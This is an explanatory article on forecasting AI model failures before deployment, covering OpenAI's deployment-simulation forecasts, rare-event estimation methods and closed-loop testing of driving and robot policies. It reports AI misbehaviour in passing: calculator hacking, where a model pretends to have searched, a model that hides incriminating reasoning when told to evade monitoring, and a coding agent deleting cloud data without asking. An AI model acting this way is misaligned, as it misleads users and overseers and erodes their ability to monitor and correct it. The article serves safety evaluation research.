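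If the bias is constant across models, one way to correct for it is to apply the simulated percentage change to the last observed rate. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to the real GPT-5.2 rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the same correction gives 81, further from the observed 110 than the direct forecast of 92, so the bias evidently isn't the same for both models in every category.

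### What the researchers fixed in advance

Researchers preregister a study by recording their predictions and tests before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They say nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The categories, tests and measurement period stayed the same.

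They then found two mistakes, this time after seeing the outcomes. One was in the code behind the difficult-prompt forecasts, and correcting it improved those forecasts. The other was a copying error. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The observed rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, so the error had made the old rates seem much less predictive than they were.

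| Version of the analysis | Simulation against old rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, with both corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

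The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but according to the paper's appendix, the comparison should not be called confirmatory because the last corrections came after the outcomes were known. OpenAI could have used only the forecasts in the first row to decide whether to release GPT-5.4, and those forecasts passed neither test. The April forecasts are a fair trial of the improved simulation because the team had not yet seen the outcomes, but they were made after the release.

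OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered without mentioning the revision, and compares them with the simpler methods only where rates changed by at least 1.5 times. The Decoder's news article, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, likewise reports 92% against 54% but not the failure to beat the old rates, although the paper gives both results.

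The third registered prediction was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in GPT-5.4 traffic at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. With 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate should turn up about 20 times, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The audit of real traffic found nothing new. But the calculation depends on the audit detecting anything that occurs at least ten times, which the study didn't test.

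### Separating the replay from the conversations

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong because GPT-5.2's conversations differed from GPT-5.4's or because the replay was unrealistic. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. They write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and 5.4→5.4 for GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from its own.

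In the 5.4→5.4 replay, the model and the conversations are the same as in real use. Apart from chance, any difference between its rate and the real one must come from the replay environment. Comparing 5.4→5.2 with 5.4→5.4 keeps the model and the environment the same, so that difference comes from the conversations. The two multiply to give the whole error:

forecast / observed = (5.4→5.4 / observed) × (5.4→5.2 / 5.4→5.4)

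Suppose the real rate is 40, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and replaying old conversations gives 30. The replay environment halves the rate, and using old conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own raises it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. A good forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is good, and fixing just one of the errors could make the forecast worse.

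For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search today may not return what it returned when the user asked. For coding agents, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' responses.

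That is encouraging, since engineers can improve a replay environment but can't know future conversations. It also suggests that the old model's replies in the prefixes did little harm here. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large jump in a model's abilities, when users might bring it quite different work.

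Old conversations can also become outdated while the model stays the same. A category's rate often varied more during the weeks one model was in use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users' requests may not explain all of the variation. The GPT-5.4 forecasts for two weeks in March used conversations from 11 December to 31 January. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

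### Calculator hacking

The audit step is meant to find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic during these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and involves a model using its web browsing tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for information.

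When Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it identified the behaviour. They argue that an audit before release would therefore have found it. The prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, which didn't have the habit, so reading those conversations would not have revealed it. The simulation could reveal it because the prefixes included the kinds of request that triggered it in GPT-5.1.

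The researchers describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI notes that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The researchers also knew by then what GPT-5.1 had done. A stronger test would be to find an unknown behaviour in a simulation and then see it in real traffic. Rare failures are much harder to find this way, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure any that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

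Calculator hacking also produced the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4. The two results are compatible, because an audit can reveal a behaviour from a few clear examples, whereas a frequency forecast is accurate only if the behaviour occurs as often in the replay as in use. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, so small differences in the replay environment could plausibly affect it strongly.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

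OpenAI ran this study on its own models, with its own data and grader. Outside researchers can't repeat the main comparison because the conversations are private. They could replay public conversations instead, and Williams and colleagues tested how much less accurate that would be.

The researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted rates of misbehavior differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

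An outside auditor would also not see the model's private reasoning. For the misalignment categories, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate given the age of the conversations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a prediction between about 1 and 110 in 100,000. This is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to detect whether a rate has doubled.

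WildChat messages elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though users wrote them at least a year before the model existed. WildChat gave much worse predictions for other behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large for the six most relevant categories as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they gave the model few chances to lie about a tool or claim to be working in the background.

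Anyone can give the same public conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four developers, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

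The agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either predicts real use, since Sheahan and Carroll had no access to the other companies' traffic. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. They got almost the same order when they repeated the grading with o3, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasts in later system cards

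OpenAI has used the method in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the pipeline "still experimental" and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. For instance, OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations may have led the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none. The card also says that the forecasts cover only the model. ChatGPT has other safeguards that block some bad replies, so fewer should reach users than the forecasts suggest.

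The GPT-5.5 forecasts should have provided a second test like the one for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. In the later card, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new series, but found no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the change in measurement. Freezing the graders for one release doesn't help if the measurement changes before anyone checks the forecast.

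The GPT-5.6 card reports median errors of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misalignment. These come from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with its real traffic, as in the 5.4→5.4 comparison. They show that the replay environment was fairly realistic, but they exclude any error from a change in the conversations, so they aren't forecast errors. One advantage of this check is that OpenAI can run it before releasing the new model.

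OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than a simulation of GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to two would count as significant on average, so a few of the reported changes could be noise.

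OpenAI also simulated its employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent. The simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. When employees began using the model, monitoring found an increase of similar size. This is a useful check of the prediction against real work, although the card covers it in one sentence and OpenAI used similar automated judgements in the simulation and the monitoring.

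OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

The comparison also depends on how much each model reveals in its written reasoning, which the grader reads to judge misbehaviour. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. OpenAI found this largely in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also behaved better in several tests that looked at its actions, so better concealment probably doesn't explain all of the fall in flags. But if the grader catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, the improvement would look larger than it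 is.

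## Predicting failures too rare to appear in tests

Deployment simulation can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in about 200,000 messages, but a popular model handles so many messages that much rarer failures will happen. Suppose a model causes serious harm in one conversation in 10 million. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a failure, but a billion conversations with users would produce about 100. Even if the test conversations perfectly resemble real ones, the developer has to extrapolate from them to the far larger number the model will handle.

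### What a clean test rules out

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A million conversations without a failure therefore put the failure rate below 3 in a million. At 3 in a million, a billion conversations would contain 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million takes 30 million conversations without a failure.

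The trials also have to be independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that tasks linked through an agent's memory or tools are not independent. Ten thousand steps from 100 agent runs may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The limit applies only to inputs like those tested, so a million English conversations without a failure are no evidence about conversations in Turkish.

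Developers can learn more from the same number of trials by using stratified sampling, which tests groups of inputs separately and weights each group's results by its share of use. Suppose 1% of conversations concern medicines. If a million test conversations about medicines produce no failures, the group adds less than 3 in 100 million to the overall failure rate. But the other 99% of conversations need their own test, and even if a million of those produce no failures, they could still add almost 3 in a million. Stratified sampling therefore helps a lot only if the developer already knows which groups contain the failures.

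### Extrapolating to the worst query

A pass/fail test treats a query that nearly produced a harmful reply the same as one that never would. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this lost information. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that a reply shows the harmful behaviour, and turn it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the largest of many samples tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores:

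log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability:

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Suppose that, according to the fitted line, the worst of 100 queries fails once in 10⁶ replies and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, and on this line each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies it by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of 2.67, or one failure in about 460 replies, and the worst of 100,000 would have an exponent of 1.78, or one in about 60. A test with one reply to each of 1,000 queries would probably have found no failures.

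The same tail gives the share of queries whose probability of a bad reply exceeds some threshold. It also gives the chance of at least one bad reply when each query gets one reply, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of a bad reply to query i.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence, because measuring this takes much less computation than generating many replies. The forecasts fit a line to the top ten scores, while the simpler baseline fits a bell curve to all of them.

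| Forecast | Queries tested | Queries forecast | Average error, tail fit | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Forecasts that are too low make the system look safer than it is, and the tail fit's were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

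A model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words, so the probability of one sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of harm. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when they assumed that no new query would be worse than the worst one in the test. This result covers only probabilities high enough to show up in a few hundred replies.

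### How far the line can go

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. But going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and small errors in the shape of the tail grow quickly over that range.

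*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a more general formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, for the amount y by which a score exceeds a high threshold:

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The straight line corresponds to ξ = 0. If ξ is negative, scores have an upper limit, and if it is positive, extreme scores are more common than the line predicts. Applying three values of ξ to the example above, with the same σ and the threshold at the top 1% of queries, gives these failure probabilities for the worst query:

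| Number of queries | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 million | 1 in 63 | 1 in 6 | 3 in 4 |

These three tails would be very hard to tell apart using ten scores from a test of 1,000 queries. At 10 million queries, a model with the first tail usually refuses even the worst request, while a model with the last usually complies with it.

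### Making rare failures common

In importance sampling, which needs no such curve, the researcher makes failures more frequent and then corrects for this with the same kind of weights that off-policy evaluation applies to logs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, did this by changing the inputs. They asked how often random text would make a small language model choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely, sampled those more often, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. Each estimate used 65,536 model calls. Ordinary sampling with that many calls would usually have missed the token entirely. To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

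Importance sampling beat ordinary sampling, but it didn't match the accuracy of 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, the search often found no input that produced them and so returned an estimate of zero. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

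Some failures may be impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. The probability of any one output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. So they also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding a failure. This extrapolation was less accurate than importance sampling, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

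A model can also fail only rarely on a given input, because it chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

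To avoid generating 10,000 replies, the researchers alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that refuses less often. Suppose the original complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version complies in 20% of replies. If each harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, it counts as 1/2,000 of a reply. About 100 of every 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, so together they count as 0.05 of a reply, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

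A reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, which made old logs nearly useless for evaluating new language models. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by having the original model write everything after the first part of a reply, so that each later token has a weight of 1. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

That comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 replies are too few to check. The method also needs access to the model's weights and an automated judge to detect harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies.

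Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on much rarer events, with known probabilities down to 1 in a billion. They train a copy of the model to produce the event, without needing examples of it first. For one family of events, the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million, even with training included. The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

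Yang and colleagues also describe a danger they call under-coverage. Suppose an agent can destroy a database in two equally likely ways, and the altered copy makes only one of them common. Nearly every estimate will be about half the true probability, and because the estimates will agree with each other, repeating them won't reveal the error.

The same approach can compare models that almost never fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which benchmark inputs are likely to cause errors and samples those more often. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy.

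### Failures outside the sampled population

An accurate estimate for one request may not apply to the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

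They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% had other versions in the 30%. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests but gives little evidence about new kinds of request.

A tail fit can miss a rare kind of task even when the population stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that Jones and colleagues' forecast may be far too low if a dangerous kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. Suppose such a task makes up one query in 20,000 and the system fails it half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of including it, while 100,000 queries in use would include about five. In the earlier example, the forecast failure rate for the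 worst of those 100,000 queries was 1 in 60, but the actual rate would be 1 in 2.

Changes in use can add failures that no earlier query could have caused. Suppose a developer fits the tail to conversations from before the model could delete files, then adds a deletion tool. If 1% of conversations use the tool, and the model deletes something the user needed in one in 10,000 of those, that adds 1,000 failures per billion conversations. Jones and colleagues didn't test such a shift. They acknowledge that people may use models in new settings as the models become more capable, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

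Importance sampling doesn't remove this limitation, because its weights convert the results back to whatever population the researcher specified. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies to prompts drawn from artificial random distributions. The probabilities varied substantially with the distribution, and the researchers warn against treating them as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

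Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest probabilities after release and updating the forecast as use changes. A developer could also give the deletion tool to a few users first, so that the sample includes conversations that use it. For those conversations, the count n in the 3/n limit starts from zero. After 100,000 of them without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, and the developer would need a hundred times as many without a failure to lower that limit to 3 in 10 million.

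## Predicting cars, robots and software agents from recorded runs

The estimates of rare failures treat each query as a separate trial. But in a long run, a system's earlier actions determine its later inputs, so a small mistake can lead to a situation the recorded run never reached. A car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb gets a camera view that a careful driver's log doesn't contain, so it may steer worse.

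### How a small error grows

Suppose a system imitates an expert, such as a human driver, and has a 0.1% chance at each step of leaving the expert's path. An open-loop test takes every input from the expert's log, which in effect puts the system back on the path before each step. Over 100 steps, the test finds 0.1 errors on average. If the system acts for itself and can't return to the path, leaving it at step 20 means spending 81 steps off it. The expected number of steps off the path is then

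Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 4.9, for t from 1 to 100

| Length of run | Errors in an open-loop test | Steps off the path, without recovery | Steps off the path, if each departure lasts 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 | 3 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps doubles the open-loop errors but nearly quadruples the time off the path without recovery.

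Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the run's length. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the system departs from the expert's choice on the expert's own inputs. Over T steps, the system's total cost J and the expert's total cost J* satisfy

J ≤ J* + T²ε

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They cite a system that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it has an error rate of 0.1% when given the correct previous item, it can make 4.7 errors in 100 items when it has to use its own previous output. That is about half of what the bound allows, which is at most 10 extra errors for 100 steps and ε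 = 0.001.

The cost can grow much more slowly if mistakes are easy to correct. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which is proportional to the length of the run, T, as long as u stays small. But ε here is the error rate on the inputs that the system's own actions produce, which the expert's log doesn't contain. Their training method, DAgger, collects these inputs by letting the system act and recording what the expert would have done in each situation it reached.

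Driving systems show the same gap. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found very similar open-loop errors for three driving policies. But when a network called UniAD controlled the car in simulation, its prediction error grew well beyond its open-loop error the further ahead it predicted. Planning more often didn't necessarily close the gap.

### Scoring a driver on logged frames

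In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well an open-loop score predicts driving performance. They trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator by imitating an automated driver. They measured each network's steering error on logged camera frames, then had the network attempt 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data.

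Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. This rose to 0.54 when the logged drives included random disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 with frames from two extra cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right. The side cameras show roughly what the car would see if it were pointing off course, so their frames test whether a network would steer back.

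Two networks had almost the same error in the new town, 0.0065 and 0.0066, but completed 36% and 56% of their trips. With 25 trips each, some of that difference could be chance. In a clearer case, two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake at a junction barely changes an error averaged over thousands of frames.

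The choice of error measure also mattered. Codevilla and colleagues compared networks in 12 groups that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data. The network with the lowest squared error was also the best driver in 6 of the 12 groups. Counting the frames on which the error exceeded 10% of the correct steering angle identified the best driver in 10. Adding up errors over several consecutive frames to capture drift did no better than averaging them frame by frame.

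Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated another weakness of real recordings in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They tested Ego-MLP, a planner built from a small neural network that receives the car's speed, acceleration and turning, plus a command such as "turn left", but no camera images. They used nuScenes, a collection of real drives, to compare it with UniAD and VAD, two much more elaborate planners that use both cameras and the car's own motion.

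| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that hit an obstacle | Planned paths that cross a road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Ego-MLP did about as well as the others on the two usual measures, shown in the second and third columns. Li and colleagues saw its weakness only when they counted how often the planned path crossed a road edge. Replacing VAD's camera images with blank ones hardly affected its planned paths, but changing the car's reported speed affected them a lot.

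This is partly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. A planner can also infer from the recorded motion what the human driver has already decided. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the planner can continue braking without detecting the pedestrian. In a closed-loop test, the planner would have to start braking itself.

### Approximating a closed loop from a log

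NAVSIM, a driving benchmark introduced in 2024, scores a plan by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the human driver's path. As *BLUE* (2026) describes it, a planner receives the sensor data from one moment in a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A simple model of a car then follows the plan while the other cars repeat their recorded movements. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort, so a planner can choose a different path from the human's and still score well. But the planner plans only once, so its mistakes can't affect later inputs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classifies NAVSIM as an open-loop test.

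Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a second round of planning. Before testing any planner, they reconstruct each scene in 3D from the recorded images. They then render camera views from positions around where the human driver was four seconds later. These positions are half a metre apart across the road, up to 2 metres to either side, and 5 metres apart along it.

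In the first round, the planner plans from the real images, and a simulation with reacting traffic carries the car to an endpoint. In the second, it plans again from each rendered position. Positions near its own endpoint count most:

weight ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the rendered position to the endpoint, and σ² is 0.1. The final score is the first-round score multiplied by the weighted average from the second round.

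Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.3 metres to the left of the human's position. With distances in metres, the rendered view from the human's position gets about 40% of the weight, the view from half a metre to the left gets 52%, and the other views share the rest. If the planner scores 0.9 from the human's position and 0.3 from everywhere else, the weighted average is 0.54 and the final score is 0.49. A test with only the first round would have given 0.9.

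The rendered views cover a limited area. The weights always add up to 1, so a planner that ends up 4 metres to one side is still scored from the nearest views, 2 metres away. Cao and colleagues also discard positions where the car would already have collided or left the road, so the test can measure recovery from small errors but not serious ones.

Pseudo-simulation's scores for 83 planners had a correlation of 0.89 with their results in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. With only one round of planning, the correlation was 0.83. The average distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. The second round therefore helped, but most of the improvement over the distance measure came from scoring what the plan would lead to. Pseudo-simulation also requires fewer plans, about 13 per scene compared with 80 in nuPlan, although reconstructing a scene takes one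 to two hours.

As with the image classifiers, a high correlation across weak and strong systems is poor evidence of how the best ones rank. The 83 planners included some that just continue at a constant speed. The closed-loop runs also lasted only eight seconds, which leaves little time for errors to accumulate. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict driving on real roads.

The planners in that comparison also received the true positions of other vehicles and a detailed map, so the comparison didn't test the rendered images. To test those, Cao and colleagues gave a planner trained only on real images rendered copies of them. Its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, although it became noticeably worse at identifying roads and vehicles. When it started from the displaced positions, the score fell to 44.2. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the planner's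 difficulty with being off the human's path.

On a set of difficult scenes tested with pseudo-simulation, a planner that uses only the car's past motion scored 14.1 in March 2026, while the best submitted planner that year scored 54.5. Ego-MLP, which works similarly, had looked as good as the leading planners on nuScenes. The two tests use different scenes as well as different scoring, so the wider gap can't all be attributed to pseudo-simulation.

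Full closed-loop simulation also depends on predicting how other drivers behave. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) explains that when the tested car departs from the log, the models controlling surrounding cars face situations less and less like their training data, and that existing benchmarks don't adequately test how those models react. An aggressive planner would look safe if the simulated drivers around it always braked in time.

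Checking a simulation against reality requires real and simulated versions of the same drive. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructs a 450-metre residential street in Munich from a recording made by a research vehicle. It compares the real drive with an ordinary CARLA simulation of the street and with a version whose camera images are rendered from the recording. A comparison on one quiet street with a 30 km/h limit can expose errors in the images or the road layout, but it can't show how often the car would crash in a city.

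### Comparing simulated and real robots

Robot developers can check a simulator by running several policies on the same tasks in simulation and on the real robot, then comparing each policy's two success rates. Suppose four policies for picking up objects give these results.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 45% |
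| 3 | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Simulator A ranks all four policies correctly, and its results have a correlation of 1 with the real ones, but they are on average 25 percentage points too low. Simulator B has an average error of 10 points, but it puts policies 2 and 3 in the wrong order. A developer choosing a policy would prefer A, while a factory that needs to know how many objects the robot will drop would get better estimates from B.

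Every result from simulator A is half the real rate, so the developer could double the simulator's prediction for a fifth policy. This works only if the simulator's flaws affect the new policy in the same way as the first four. Suppose the simulated objects are more slippery than real ones, and the first four policies all grip with two fingers. A policy that scoops objects up from below might be unaffected by the slipperiness, and doubling its score would then make the prediction much too high.

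Cherep and colleagues describe learned controllers for walking robots that got much worse when moved from simulation to a real robot. A simple repeating movement that had performed just as well in simulation kept working on the real robot. A correction fitted only to the learned controllers would therefore have been wrong for the repeating movement.

The simulator's score can also leave out hardware damage. Cherep and colleagues cite controllers that switch each motor fully on or fully off and score as well as conventional controllers in standard simulated tests. Such abrupt movements can damage a physical robot. If the score measured only how far the robot walked, even a simulator with perfect physics would rank the two types equally.

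Real robot trials are slow, so the real success rates are often uncertain too. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and each gets 20 real trials. The worse policy will do better in about one comparison in five, and the two will tie in about one in ten. When the worse policy does better, even a perfect simulator's ranking will look wrong. More trials in simulation wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the real ones.

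Learned video simulators remove the need to build each scene by hand. A model trained on recordings of robots takes the latest camera images and the robot's next command, and generates the images that should follow. The robot's policy uses those images to choose another command, and the cycle repeats. The simulator for shopping and question-answering agents described earlier does the same with text.

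This makes the test closed-loop, but it also lets the simulator's errors compound. If a generated cup shifts by 1 millimetre in each frame, it will have moved 10 centimetres after 100 frames, and the policy will reach for the wrong place. If nearly all the training recordings show successful grasps, the model may also generate a lifted cup when the gripper has missed it. That would raise every policy's success rate in the simulator, especially for policies that miss often. A check against real trials therefore needs to include policies that fail often, and to compare both the policies' ranking and their success rates.

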